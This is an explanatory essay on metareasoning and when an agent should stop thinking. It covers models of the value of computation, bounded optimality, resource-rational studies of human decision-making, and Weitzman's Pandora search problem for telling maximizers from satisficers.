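An agent can estimate the value of computation roughly and accept some mistakes. Lin and colleagues used a planner that keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action and lowers these bounds as it runs. Their method assumes that the next round of planning will lower each bound by no more than the last round did, and that the agent will act after that round. It then estimates whether the new bounds could change the recommended action. The computation needed for this estimate grows only in proportion to the number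 of actions.

They tested it on a simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells with shifting winds. When the agent could think without being blown off course, the method beat rules such as "plan for a fixed number of rounds, then go", even when the number of rounds was the best one for each setting. It did poorly on a grid where the wind pushed the agent away from its goal whenever it stopped to think. Planning for one to three rounds was nearly optimal there, but the rough estimate sometimes kept the agent thinking until it drifted somewhere hard to escape.

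The one-step rule stops too early, but Lin and colleagues got worse results when they looked more than one step ahead, because each further step relied on the predictions before it and the errors accumulated. An agent with poor estimates may therefore do better with a crude rule than with a more faithful one.

The blinkered policy from Hay and colleagues plans several samples ahead, but only for one option at a time. It holds the other options at their current expected utilities, so only the best of them matters, and backward induction can solve the smaller problem that remains. With five options and up to 24 samples in total, the full problem has about 131 million belief states, while the problem for a single option has 325.

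The agent could carry out any plan that the blinkered policy evaluates, including computing once and stopping. The policy's estimate therefore lies between the one-step estimate and the true value of computation. The policy continues wherever the one-step rule would, and also in some states where the one-step rule stops too early. But it misses any value that comes from combining discoveries about different options. It also doesn't apply directly to the planning tree, where a single reward affects every path that runs through it.

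### Fixing the cost of the top level

The regress also ends if the highest level is so simple that it takes only a small, constant amount of time. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) divides the total time into three parts: solving the problem, metareasoning about how to solve it, and a constant *t*<sub>mm</sub> for deciding how to divide the time between the other two.

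In their simplest case, the only question is when to stop. The quality of the answer after *t* seconds is 1 − e<sup>−*kt*</sup>, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and each second costs *c*. The best stopping time is the point where the next moment's improvement equals its cost:

*t*\* = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net utility of 0.23. If each second of delay loses twice as much utility (*c* = 0.08), it should work for only 2.23 seconds, and the net utility falls to 0.02. Evaluating the formula takes 0.01 seconds in this example and lowers the agent's utility by less than a thousandth of a unit, so the agent doesn't need to work out whether the evaluation is worthwhile.

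Some metareasoning also makes the later work faster, for instance by finding a better formulation of the problem. Suppose an agent needs an answer of quality 0.9, which takes 23 seconds at *k* = 0.1. If each second of preparation raises *k* by 0.05, Horvitz and Breese's condition for the minimum total time gives 4.8 seconds of preparation and 6.8 seconds of work, which halves the total. If a second of preparation raises *k* by less than about 0.004, the agent should start work immediately.

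These formulas take little compute to use because somebody did the calculus beforehand. To use them, the agent also has to know how fast the answer will improve, and on a new problem it may not.

### Working out the stopping rule in advance

An anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any time and gives better answers the longer it runs. Its progress often varies from one run to the next, so it helps to check the quality of its answer along the way. In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) run the algorithm on many problems and record how often an answer improves from one quality level to another in the next time step. They then apply the recursion for the metalevel decision problem, with the current answer's quality and the elapsed time as the state. This gives a table showing whether to stop or continue at each quality and time.

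The agent computes a table of whether to stop or continue before it faces a real problem. With 100 levels of quality and 100 time steps, this takes about a million simple operations. Afterwards, the agent only has to look up an entry. Hansen and Zilberstein call this approach "compilation of metareasoning", a phrase they borrow from Horvitz. If checking on progress itself takes time or computation, the table can also specify how long to run before the next check.

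The table is optimal if the current quality contains everything relevant to future progress and the agent can observe that quality. Both conditions can fail. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A route of length 260 is excellent if the shortest possible route is 250 and terrible if it is 100, but the program can't determine which until it has solved the problem, so it has to estimate its progress from indirect signs.

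Building the table also requires a model of how the work tends to progress. Hansen and Cohen (1992) had already studied the related problem of monitoring a task with a deadline. They reported that an agent without such a model can learn the same rule through reinforcement learning.

### Learning to estimate the value of computation

A table needs an entry for every state, which is infeasible for problems as large as the planning tree. Callaway and colleagues replaced the table with a short formula whose weights a program learns. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, starts from two bounds on the gain from continuing, before subtracting any penalty for computing. The gain is at least that of a single computation and at most the value of perfect information. Both bounds are usually much easier to compute than the value of computation.

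In the stock-prediction task, after a single sample that points to a rise, another sample alone gains 0, while knowing the true probability would be worth 1/6. The gain from continuing optimally lies somewhere in between. The method estimates the value of a computation as a mixture:

*w*<sub>1</sub> × one-step gain + *w*<sub>2</sub> × value of perfect information + *w*<sub>3</sub> × value of perfect information about the relevant part − *w*<sub>4</sub> × *c*.

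The third term is there because the value of complete knowledge can be a very loose upper bound. Simulating a tornado hitting one city gives no information about 29 others, so the term counts only what the agent would gain from knowing what will happen to that city. The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which keeps the estimated gain between the bounds. The weight on the cost is at least 1, and it can be larger because the first computation may lead to others, which add to the cost.

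The program learns the weights by trial and error in simulation. It picks a set of weights and makes many decisions with them. At each step, it performs the computation with the highest estimated value, or stops if no estimate is positive. It records the average reward minus the penalty for computation, then uses a statistical model of how this result depends on the weights to choose which weights to try next. No one gives the program the true value of any computation.

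For the stock-prediction task, Callaway and colleagues could check the formula's terms directly, because backward induction gives the exact values. When they fitted the formula to these values with unrestricted weights, it explained 90.8% to 100% of the variation, depending on the cost per sample. At a cost of 0.1, the best fit was exactly the one-step value. At 0.001, the weights were 0.76 for the value of perfect information, 0.46 for the one-step gain and 4.5 for the cost. After one rise, this formula gives another sample a value of about 0.12, while the one-step rule gives it a value of −0.001.

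The program then learned its weights from 500 trials of 2,500 simulated decisions each. The resulting policy was at most 5.19% worse than the optimal one. The gap was largest at the lowest cost and was not statistically significant above a cost of 0.0025. At the costs where more than one sample was worthwhile, the policy did 20.3% better than the one-step rule on average. Training took more than a million simulated decisions for a problem that backward induction can solve exactly, so these results are mainly evidence that the method works where the answer is known.

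Callaway and colleagues also tried harder tasks, in which the agent chooses among two to five uncertain options or plans a path through a tree. The scores are averages after subtracting the penalty for computing.

| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning, per step of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | too slow for large trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Learned formula | 0.654 | 0.392 |
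| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| General-purpose neural network | 0.58 | not tested |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The neural network was a deep Q-network, which learns by reinforcement to predict the long-run reward of each action. It did worse than the one-step rule, even though it trained on more than five times as many decisions as the learned formula. The formula had a large advantage because its designers had built in the right quantities.

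Those quantities bound the gain only if further computation doesn't make decisions worse. An ideal agent can always ignore an unhelpful result, but *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that extra computation can have negative value for language models that act step by step in an environment. This is a reason to measure the effect of further thinking in such systems instead of assuming that it is never harmful.

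Callaway and colleagues then counted the learned policy's own running time. In their tornado scenario, an emergency manager has 24 hours to run simulations for 10 or 30 cities, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took one to three milliseconds. Even when they assumed it took 3.6 seconds, the manager ran at most one fewer simulation, and she made better decisions than if she had divided the simulations equally among the cities. With unrealistically fast simulations, the learned policy often still did better than equal division when it could run only half as many. It did worse once choosing a simulation took much longer than running one.

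### Judging the whole program

The tornado test counts the time spent on metareasoning but still treats it as a separate activity. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality removes the separation. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environments:

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = the program *l* that maximizes *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**),

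where *M* is the machine, **E** is the set of environments with their probabilities, and *V* is the average utility that results from running *l*. Their example is chess under tournament rules on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. The memory can hold a finite, though absurdly large, number of different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters.

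This definition ends the regress because it judges the program as a whole. It doesn't require the program to choose its computations optimally, or to choose optimally how to choose them. A program that takes four minutes per move to estimate the value of further analysis will lose games on time, and those losses count against it just as blunders do. If a little metareasoning wins more games than it loses, the best program will include it.

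The best program may not metareason at all. Russell and Subramanian considered a machine that reads postcodes on letters using several recognition procedures, some fast and some accurate. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program always runs the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. If the next letter may arrive at any moment, it can be better to run a series of increasingly slow and accurate procedures and use the best result available when it arrives. In their simulation, at six letters a minute, the best series did about 7% better than the best single procedure. In both cases the designers weighed accuracy against time, and the program only follows a fixed plan. It has nothing to adapt to, however, because in this model running a procedure gives no information about how hard a particular letter is to read.

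### What training can pay for in advance

Training can do the work that Russell and Subramanian assigned to designers, and they proved a version of this for their simple machines. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the quality estimates are accurate to within ε<sub>q</sub>, then with high probability the assembled program falls short of the bounded optimum by at most ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>. No such guarantee covers the training of large neural networks, but the work is divided in the same way. Weighing the benefits of more thinking against the time it takes requires a lot of computation, but this happens during training, over many problems, and the finished system only has to apply the result.

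A network therefore doesn't need to represent the value of computation to act as if it did. Hansen and Zilberstein's table, for example, contains only the entries "stop" and "continue", with no estimate of what another minute of thinking would be worth. Yet on the problems the table was made for, an agent that follows it behaves exactly like one that recalculates the value of computation at every step.

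Some networks do learn an explicit estimate. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a network that predicts how a situation will develop and can revise each prediction up to four times. A small part of the network learns to predict how much each revision will reduce the error, which can be measured during training because the true outcome is available. In use, the network makes another revision only while the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold. This is a learned version of the one-step rule that uses prediction accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the final decision.

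What an agent prepares during training may not transfer to new conditions. An agent using a table made for a cost of 0.02 per sample will stop too late if the cost rises to 0.1, because the cost isn't one of the table's inputs. The learned formula is more flexible because the agent recalculates its terms in every new situation. Callaway and colleagues trained a single set of weights on 20 cities and 50 simulations and used it successfully with 10 and 30 cities.

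An agent can also benefit from doing some metareasoning as it works. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave language-model agents an explicit step for deciding what to work on next, and this improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. The agents also used more of their budget, which probably explains part of the gain. Still, the result fits the tornado scenario, in which choosing took little time compared with the work it directed.

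### Is the benchmark attainable, and is it well defined?

The optimal metalevel policy is a fair benchmark for real systems, even though it ignores the computation that metareasoning itself requires. Any system that halts follows some metalevel policy, whether or not it has ever calculated the value of anything. Given the same information, available computations and penalties for computation, neither that system nor the best program for its machine can get more reward on average than the optimal policy. A system whose average reward is 5% below the optimal policy's is therefore at most 5% below the best program its machine could run, and we can know this without finding that program.

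A large shortfall is harder to interpret, because it's possible that no program on that machine could do better. Finding a better program would rule that out. The neural network in the table above earned about 12% less than the optimal policy when choosing among options. Limited resources don't explain this shortfall, because a formula with four weights came within 1% of the optimal policy.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das supports bounded optimality as a goal for designing agents, but points out that it depends on which problems the agent should expect, and that there is no obvious criterion for choosing them. He adds that even once the problems are chosen, finding a provably bounded-optimal design will typically be intractable. This intractability matters less for benchmarking than for designing agents, because the optimal metalevel policy still provides an upper limit on performance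 wherever someone can compute or estimate it.

The best achievable score depends on the set of problems, which is a limitation. It is a definite number once a researcher fixes the problems, the machine and the penalty for each computation. But a trained network has at least two natural sets of problems, the ones it was trained on and the ones people give it later. It may also have two penalties, the one used in training and whatever its users lose by waiting. A network can stop at nearly the best time by one of these standards and much too early by another, so the claim that it thinks too little is incomplete until someone specifies the problems and the penalty.

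## Do people stop thinking when the theory says they should?

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, evaluated 200 million positions per second. Callaway and colleagues point out that Kasparov played almost as well while evaluating about three per second. He probably judged each position better, but someone who looks at so few also has to choose them well and know when to stop looking. People might therefore come close to the optimal metalevel policy even though they can't calculate it. Psychologists have tested this by calculating the optimal policy for a small task and comparing people's behaviour with it.

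### From a standard for programs to a hypothesis about people

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs. In the mid-2010s several groups of researchers, including Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum, began to apply the idea to the human mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned it into a general method. Out of all the procedures *h* that a human brain can carry out, they look for the one that maximizes

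E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*h*)],

where *u* is the utility of the resulting judgement or decision. The cost covers the time *h* takes and the mental resources it ties up, valued at what the person could have gained by using them elsewhere. The restriction to what a brain can do matters a lot. Counting and recalling a memory may be available, while exact calculation with probabilities is not.

The method has five steps:

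1. Describe the problem that some mental ability solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which procedures the mind could use to approximate that solution, what they cost and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Find the procedure with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare the answers and reaction times it would produce with those of real people.
5. If they disagree, revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

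The third step turns the theory into a hypothesis about minds. If evolution and learning have adapted people well to their problems, people should behave as if they followed the best procedure. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and practice solve the maximization in advance and usually leave the person with a simple rule, so nobody has to solve it in their head. This partly answers Simon's objection that organisms don't know how much time and effort further search will take, since a person can have a good rule without knowing why it is good. Lieder and Griffiths also expect the rules to be imperfect, because nobody has enough experience to be fully adapted to the world.

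### Too much evidence, or a single sample

The most direct evidence on stopping comes from simple judgements. A participant watches moving dots, decides whether more of them are going left or right, and then gets the next display. The aim is to earn as many points per second as possible. In the standard model of such decisions, the brain adds up the evidence for "right" minus the evidence for "left" and responds when the total passes a threshold in either direction. A high threshold makes answers accurate but slow. In 2006 Bogacz and colleagues worked out which threshold earns the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that later comparisons found people set the threshold too high and gather too much evidence before they answer.

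This was unexpected because research on judgement had often concluded that people decide too quickly. The one-step rule also can't produce this error if it uses the right cost.

Other behaviour that looks careless may be close to optimal. Suppose one option wins 70% of the time and another wins 30%. Someone who always picks the better option wins 70% of the time, but people tend to pick each option about as often as it wins, which gives them a win rate of only 58%. In 2014 Vul and colleagues found that an agent seeking the most reward over a long series of choices should simulate each choice in its head only a very small number of times. An agent that runs one simulation and follows the result will pick each option as often as it wins.

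The stock-prediction task shows why one sample can be enough. The first sample raises the chance of a correct prediction from 50% to 67%, and two more raise it only to 70%. If acting on a prediction takes ten times as long as drawing a sample, an agent that draws one sample makes 21% more correct predictions per hour than one that guesses, and 13% more than one that draws three. Lieder and Griffiths say an agent should draw a single sample when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating the action. But in the stock-prediction task, guessing is better in that range, and one sample is best when acting takes between three and 39 times as long as drawing a sample.

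If the theory explains people's choices, they should run more simulations when more is at stake, and so pick the better option more consistently. Experiments with higher payments have found a gradual shift of this kind. But almost any theory in which people try harder for more money predicts the same shift, so the result only weakly supports the theory's exact calculation.

### Where people look before they choose

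Eye movements reveal more of the decision process. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) reanalysed two experiments on choosing snacks. Each participant rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices among snacks they had rated positively, with two options at a time in one experiment and three in the other. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

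In the model, the chooser is unsure how much she would enjoy each snack. Every tenth of a second she gets one noisy sample, perhaps from memory, of the value of the snack she is looking at. The model subtracts a small amount from her reward for each sample, and a further amount whenever she moves her eyes to another snack.

With three snacks, the optimal policy mostly looks at the two that currently seem best, because a sample of the third is unlikely to change the choice unless its value is still very uncertain. With only two, where it looks doesn't depend on which snack is ahead, because a sample of either could change the choice. People followed the same pattern. With three snacks, they were at first about as likely to look at the worst one as at any other, but soon became much less likely to. After looking at two of the three, they were more likely to go back to the first, leaving the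 third unseen, if they had rated the first highly.

These tests are fairly demanding because the researchers fitted the model to the even-numbered trials and checked it on the odd-numbered ones. They also used the same five parameters for both experiments, so they could not adjust the model separately for choices between two snacks and choices among three.

The model did less well at predicting when people would stop. People and the optimal policy both took less time when the best snack was clearly ahead, but on difficult choices among three snacks the policy kept looking for considerably longer. With two snacks, people tended to look at both, while the policy more often chose after looking at only one. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths suggest that people may dislike uncertainty for its own sake. They estimated the cost of a sample from people's behaviour, so the experiment can test whether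 looking time varies between easy and hard choices as it should, but it can't show that people look for the right amount of time overall.

Some of the mismatch could come from approximation in the calculation. With three snacks, a belief state has six continuous dimensions, too many for an exact solution, so the researchers used a version of the learned formula from the stock-prediction task. On a related problem that they could solve exactly, the formula achieved at least 92% of the optimal reward. Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021) computed a nearly exact solution for two snacks in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, and found that it reproduces people's bias towards choosing the item they have looked at for longer.

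### Planning with every step in view

Planning is harder to observe, because someone can imagine several moves ahead without any visible sign. One solution is to hide the information planners need until they click to reveal it. In one game, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, where each position hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Each click revealed the points at one position and then blocked further clicks for three seconds. Players could reveal only positions next to the start or to one they had already revealed, and they could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked.

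People chose their clicks well. On average, they earned 0.92 fewer points per round than the best possible result for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. About 82% of their clicks continued a path that looked best so far, compared with 52% for random clicks and between 75% and 100% for the optimal policy, depending on the assumed cost of a click. The 0.92-point gap measures how well people chose what to look at, but not whether they looked at too much or too little, because it compares results at the same number of clicks.

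The optimal policy stops mainly when the best path is far enough ahead of the second best, since further clicks are then unlikely to change the plan. The best path's own value matters much less. Players responded to the lead only about a third as strongly as the optimal policy did, and to the best path's value about four-fifths as strongly. Random lapses would probably have weakened both responses to a similar degree, so it seems more likely that players were partly satisficing, stopping when a path looked good enough even though another could still turn out better.

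People also adapted to the layout of the rewards. In a version of the task that let them click anywhere, they looked at the ends of the paths first when the largest gains and losses were there, and worked backwards. When the rewards were equally large everywhere, they worked forwards from the start more than the optimal policy did, though this hurt their performance only slightly.

The one-step rule predicted behaviour in these games poorly. But Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments by the economist Xavier Gabaix and colleagues in which a one-step rule correctly predicted how people searched for information, including their mistakes. So people may look further ahead in some tasks than in others.

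Lieder and Griffiths also report that people in earlier planning experiments achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. A score as high as 86% can still come from stopping much too early. In the stock-prediction task at a cost of 0.02, the one-step rule stopped after a single sample and still earned about 86% of the optimal payoff.

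Clicking games are probably easier than ordinary planning, because the screen shows what the player has already found and players get a lot of practice with immediate feedback. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which reaction times were consistent with a model where people weigh a task's rewards against the information processing that planning requires. This suggests that the results from clicking games don't depend entirely on the clicking.

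### Good enough, and when to settle for less

In some problems, satisficing is the optimal policy. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best strategy in a gambling task where people click to uncover the payoffs of several bets. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the program found a strategy that nobody had described before. The strategy is to check only what each bet pays in the likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough, such as 22 cents. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this strategy specifically in the kind of problem where it is best. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because the researchers derived the strategy from the theory before testing people for it.

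Lieder and Griffiths also report that people lower their aspiration levels as they gather more information, as the optimal policy predicts. The stock-prediction task shows why this makes sense. At a cost of 0.02, the optimal policy stops when one outcome leads by two. That lead means a 75% chance of being right after two samples, but only 57% after 12. A lead of only two after 12 samples suggests that the outcomes are about equally likely and that more samples won't help much.

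People also have to decide when to give up trying to remember something. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2024 model that treats recall as a gradual build-up of evidence with an optimal stopping rule. In this model, the feeling of knowing an answer that won't come to mind keeps the search going when recall is still likely and ends it when further effort would probably be wasted. In 2017, Lieder and Griffiths modelled how people choose between whole strategies. In Oh and Gobet's summary, that model's agent learns from experience which way of reasoning suits each type of problem, so it can choose one without working out its value each time.

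### Objections and replies

*Resource-rational analysis* appeared with commentaries and a reply. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote the harshest commentary. They argued that people often suffer large, foreseeable losses because they are impatient, and that some have died while taking selfies. They added that if any limit of the brain can serve as an excuse, the claim that people do the best they can within their limits becomes meaningless.

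Lieder and Griffiths answered that a good rule for deciding how long to think has to work well on average, but will still fail in some cases. Making that decision itself takes time and effort, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink. They are right, but this also means that anecdotes can't settle the question either way. Settling it would take a representative sample of people's decisions, and the experiments above used tasks that researchers designed. Lieder and Griffiths conceded that researchers may mostly publish analyses of behaviour that turns out to be roughly resource-rational, although they had seen no sign of this. They also agreed that successful predictions show that the method is useful but don't prove that people are resource-rational.

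Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues pointed to a different kind of error. In a 1975 experiment, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report that archaeologists had found letters exposing the Bible as a fraud. Those who accepted the report then believed more strongly in his divinity. Thinking too little could explain why people don't change their minds enough, but it doesn't easily explain why they would change them in the wrong direction. Lieder and Griffiths cited published models in which this reaction is rational. The dispute is about how people interpret evidence and has little bearing on when they stop gathering it.

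Several commentators said that nobody has a principled way to set the penalty for thinking. The neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford noted that some models penalize the amount of information the brain represents, others the amount of calculation, and others neural activity. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes warned that the freedom to choose the penalty could undo the benefits of the method. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that this is a bottleneck and recommended measuring people's limits independently where possible, and otherwise testing a model on behaviour that it wasn't built to explain. The snack experiments partly meet the second standard, because the model had to predict new trials, but those trials came from the same people doing the same task. Any claim that someone is maximizing has this problem if the penalty was chosen to fit their behaviour.

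Even if the cost of thinking is known, it might not stay fixed. Haas and Klein (2020), in *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, objected that mental processes compete for shared resources, so one process can't be analysed on its own. The cost of another second of thought about a snack, for example, could be higher when the person is also following a conversation. Lieder and Griffiths welcomed the point but defended starting with one ability at a time.

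The philosopher Matteo Colombo asked how far people can depart from the optimum before it counts as an error. If people need rough rules even to choose between rules, they will inevitably fall somewhat short of the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths replied that any verdict should be relative to a person's goals, limits and environment. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how large a departure counts as an error.

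### Using the same method on machines

A researcher can judge a machine the same way, by solving a small metalevel decision problem exactly and comparing the machine's behaviour with the solution. In the stock-prediction task, the researcher can check each decision to stop or continue as well as the total payoff.

With a penalty of 0.02 per sample, for instance, two belief states can distinguish three simple policies. After one sample, the one-step rule stops, while the optimal policy and a satisficer that stops only at 75% confidence or higher both continue. After four samples, three showing one outcome and one showing the other, the chance of being right is 67%. The one-step rule and the optimal policy both stop there, but the satisficer continues. Real systems are likely to be noisier, so the researcher would need many trials and could then test, as in the spider game, which features of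 the situation make stopping more likely.

Machines are easier to test than people in some ways. Researchers can state the penalty for computation in the instructions or build it into training, but they usually have to infer how much a person minds the time and effort of thinking. They can also return a program to the same state thousands of times, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts. They can then stop the program early on some runs, make it continue on others, and measure how much the extra computation helped.

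The main difficulty is that exact solutions quickly become infeasible as tasks grow. Adding a third snack to the two-snack task was enough to rule one out, and a page of reasoning text has too many possible belief states to list. For most real tasks, researchers therefore have to estimate the benefit of further computation from the system's own results. They can still check those estimates on small solvable tasks, provided that the system treats small and large tasks the same way. It may not, since people's strategies in the human experiments changed with the layout of the rewards.

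## How could one tell a maximizer that pays for thinking from a satisficer?

Simon's house seller takes the first offer that reaches $15,000, which makes him a satisficer. But a seller who wants as much money as possible, minus the cost of each extra day of waiting, may do the same. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, explained why with a puzzle about Pandora, who faces closed boxes that each hold a reward of unknown size. She knows how likely each size is, and she pays a fee for every box she opens. She can stop at any time and keep the best single reward she has found.

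If the boxes are all alike, Pandora should go on opening them until she finds a reward above a fixed number *z*, which economists call the reservation value. It is the solution of

E[ max(*X* − *z*, 0) ] = *c*,

where *X* is the reward in the next box and *c* is the fee. The left side is the average amount by which the next box would beat *z*, counting zero whenever it doesn't. If Pandora already holds a reward of exactly *z*, another box gains her on average what it costs, so she has no reason to prefer either choice.

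Suppose every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The left side is then (1 − *z*)²/2, and a fee of 0.02 gives *z* = 0.8. Pandora would stop at the first reward above 0.8, just like a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level of 0.8, and the two would earn the same. They differ only when the fee changes, because only Pandora's stopping level depends on it.

| Fee per box | Reservation value | Boxes opened on average | Pandora's average payoff after fees | Payoff with a fixed level of 0.8 |
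|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

The satisficer loses less than 3% when the fee falls to a quarter of its original value and about 17% when it quadruples. A high score is therefore weak evidence of maximizing. Whether the stopping point changes with the fee is more informative.

Weitzman's formula is a one-step rule because it compares stopping with opening exactly one more box. It is optimal here because Pandora can always go back to an earlier reward, so her best available reward never falls. As that reward rises, opening another box becomes less valuable, which gives the diminishing returns that the one-step rule requires.

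### Same confidence, different prospects

Pandora only needs to know her best reward so far, because every unopened box offers the same prospects. But the prospects of further thought usually vary from problem to problem. Suppose an agent is 60% confident of its answer to each of two problems. The first is an equation, and one more step to check the solution and correct it if necessary would raise the agent's chance of being right to 95% on average. The second asks for a half-remembered date, and another step would raise the chance only to 61%. If each step carries a penalty equal to five percentage points of accuracy, the net result is a gain of 30 points on the first problem and a loss of four on the second, so the optimal rule continues only on the first.

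An agent with a fixed confidence threshold treats the two alike. With a threshold of 80% it continues on both, and with a threshold of 50% it stops on both. No threshold gets both right, because the problems differ only in how much another step would help, and the threshold takes no account of that. (A theorem about language models, discussed later, concerns how much such thresholds lose.)

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a paper on how language-model agents explore, gives an exact version of the same contrast in a small search game. One of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can commit to a box at once or first check the likeliest one, and each check shrinks the eventual prize by a fixed factor. Suppose a check leaves 65% of the prize. If there are two boxes, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, checking is worth 0.65 of the prize and guessing 0.60, so the agent should check. If there are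 three, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, checking is worth only 0.56, because a failed check leaves two boxes and the agent then needs another check, which shrinks the prize again. The agent should therefore guess, even though its confidence in the best box is 60% in both cases.

### What should make a maximizer stop sooner or later?

For a single further step, the optimal rule is to continue if

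*R* × Δ*p* > *c*,

where *R* is what a right answer is worth, Δ*p* is the expected rise in the probability of giving one, and *c* is the cost of the step. (The full rule also counts the best continuation.) Four testable predictions follow:

- **Stakes.** If *R* rises, the agent should continue in some cases where it used to stop.
- **Cost.** If *c* rises, it should stop in some cases where it used to continue.
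- **Expected progress.** Stopping should depend on Δ*p*. A hard problem deserves more thought only if the thought would help, so an agent should give up quickly on one that it has almost no chance of solving.
- **Alternatives.** If time spent on one problem takes time away from another, *c* includes what the same step would have gained there. An agent may therefore be right to leave a problem on which it is still making progress.

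The size of each response distinguishes a maximizer from a satisficer better than its direction does. In Pandora's problem with uniformly distributed rewards, dividing the fee by four halves the distance between the reservation value and the best possible reward. Doubling both *R* and *c* should change nothing, because only their ratio matters.

The order in which an agent examines its options also helps distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 to develop and will save 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, the second has a reservation value of about 58 and the first about 56, so the department should start with the second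 and develop the first only if the second fails. This is so even though the first looks better by every usual measure, including its average saving and its worst case. A satisficer who wanted a saving of at least 50 would have no reason to gamble on the second, since the first is certain to save enough.

Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't readily generalize. It assumes that the boxes are independent, that Pandora knows the costs in advance, and that she can return to any earlier reward. If opening one box taught her something about the rest, as following one line of reasoning often teaches us about another, she might stop at a different point for reasons the formula leaves out.

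### Students who looked for the largest sum

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested whether people adjust their stopping point in this way. New York University students chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions that took effort to work out. They missed the largest amount 38% of the time. Most went through the options one by one and stopped when they found an amount above a fairly steady level. In the main experiment, when the sums were simple, a fixed level for each type of problem matched about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50% for someone who stopped at random.

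Both theories predict a fixed level, so Caplin, Dean and Martin looked at how the level changed with the length of the sums and the number of options. It fell when the sums were longer, as it should if longer sums take more effort to work out. It also rose with the number of options, from about $10 with ten simple sums to about $16 with 40. An optimal searcher's level wouldn't rise, because the amounts came from the same distribution in every set and the sums were equally hard. If the students were maximizing dollars minus effort, examining one option would have to take effort worth about 32 cents in the small sets and about 6 cents in the large ones.

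The researchers also ran a version in which they paid students whatever amount they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. The longer students kept looking, the more likely they were to find a better amount too late, so the optimal level declines over time and is lower throughout than in the ordinary version. The students' level was also lower in four of the six types of problem, but the researchers found no evidence that it declined. They concluded that the students may have been satisficing in Simon's original sense, using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings. Lieder and Griffiths report that people lower their standards over time in other tasks, so whether they do so may depend on how easily they notice that continuing has become less useful.

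Simon never required a satisficer's aspiration level to stay fixed. If the level always moved to the optimal value, the satisficer would stop exactly when a maximizer did, and no one could tell the two apart from their choices. Researchers can still test an agent in conditions it hasn't had a chance to adapt to, as in this experiment, because a rule of thumb is most likely to fail there.

### If the cost is unknown, what can't be optimal?

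The test requires knowing what thinking costs the agent, because otherwise almost any single stopping point is defensible. Stopping at 0.8 is optimal for Pandora if the fee is 0.02, and stopping at 0.3 is optimal if the fee is 0.245. If the fee can also vary from problem to problem, every pattern of stopping is optimal for some set of fees, since a high fee can explain each decision to stop and a low fee each decision to continue. Economists call this an identification problem, because the data don't determine which combination of goals and costs produced them.

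Even the equation and the half-remembered date can't distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer if the penalty for each step is unknown. An agent that continues on both could be a maximizer with a penalty of less than one percentage point per step, and an agent that stops on both could be a maximizer with a penalty of more than 35.

It helps to assume that each step carries the same penalty on every problem, measured in percentage points of confidence. Suppose a satisficer stops once it reaches 80% confidence, and each problem allows only one more step. At 60%, it takes a step that gains one point, so if it were a maximizer, the penalty could be at most one point. At 82%, it stops even when another step would bring it to 97%, so the penalty would have to be at least 15 points. No single penalty fits both decisions, so together they show that the agent isn't a maximizer, although either decision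 alone would be consistent with maximizing.

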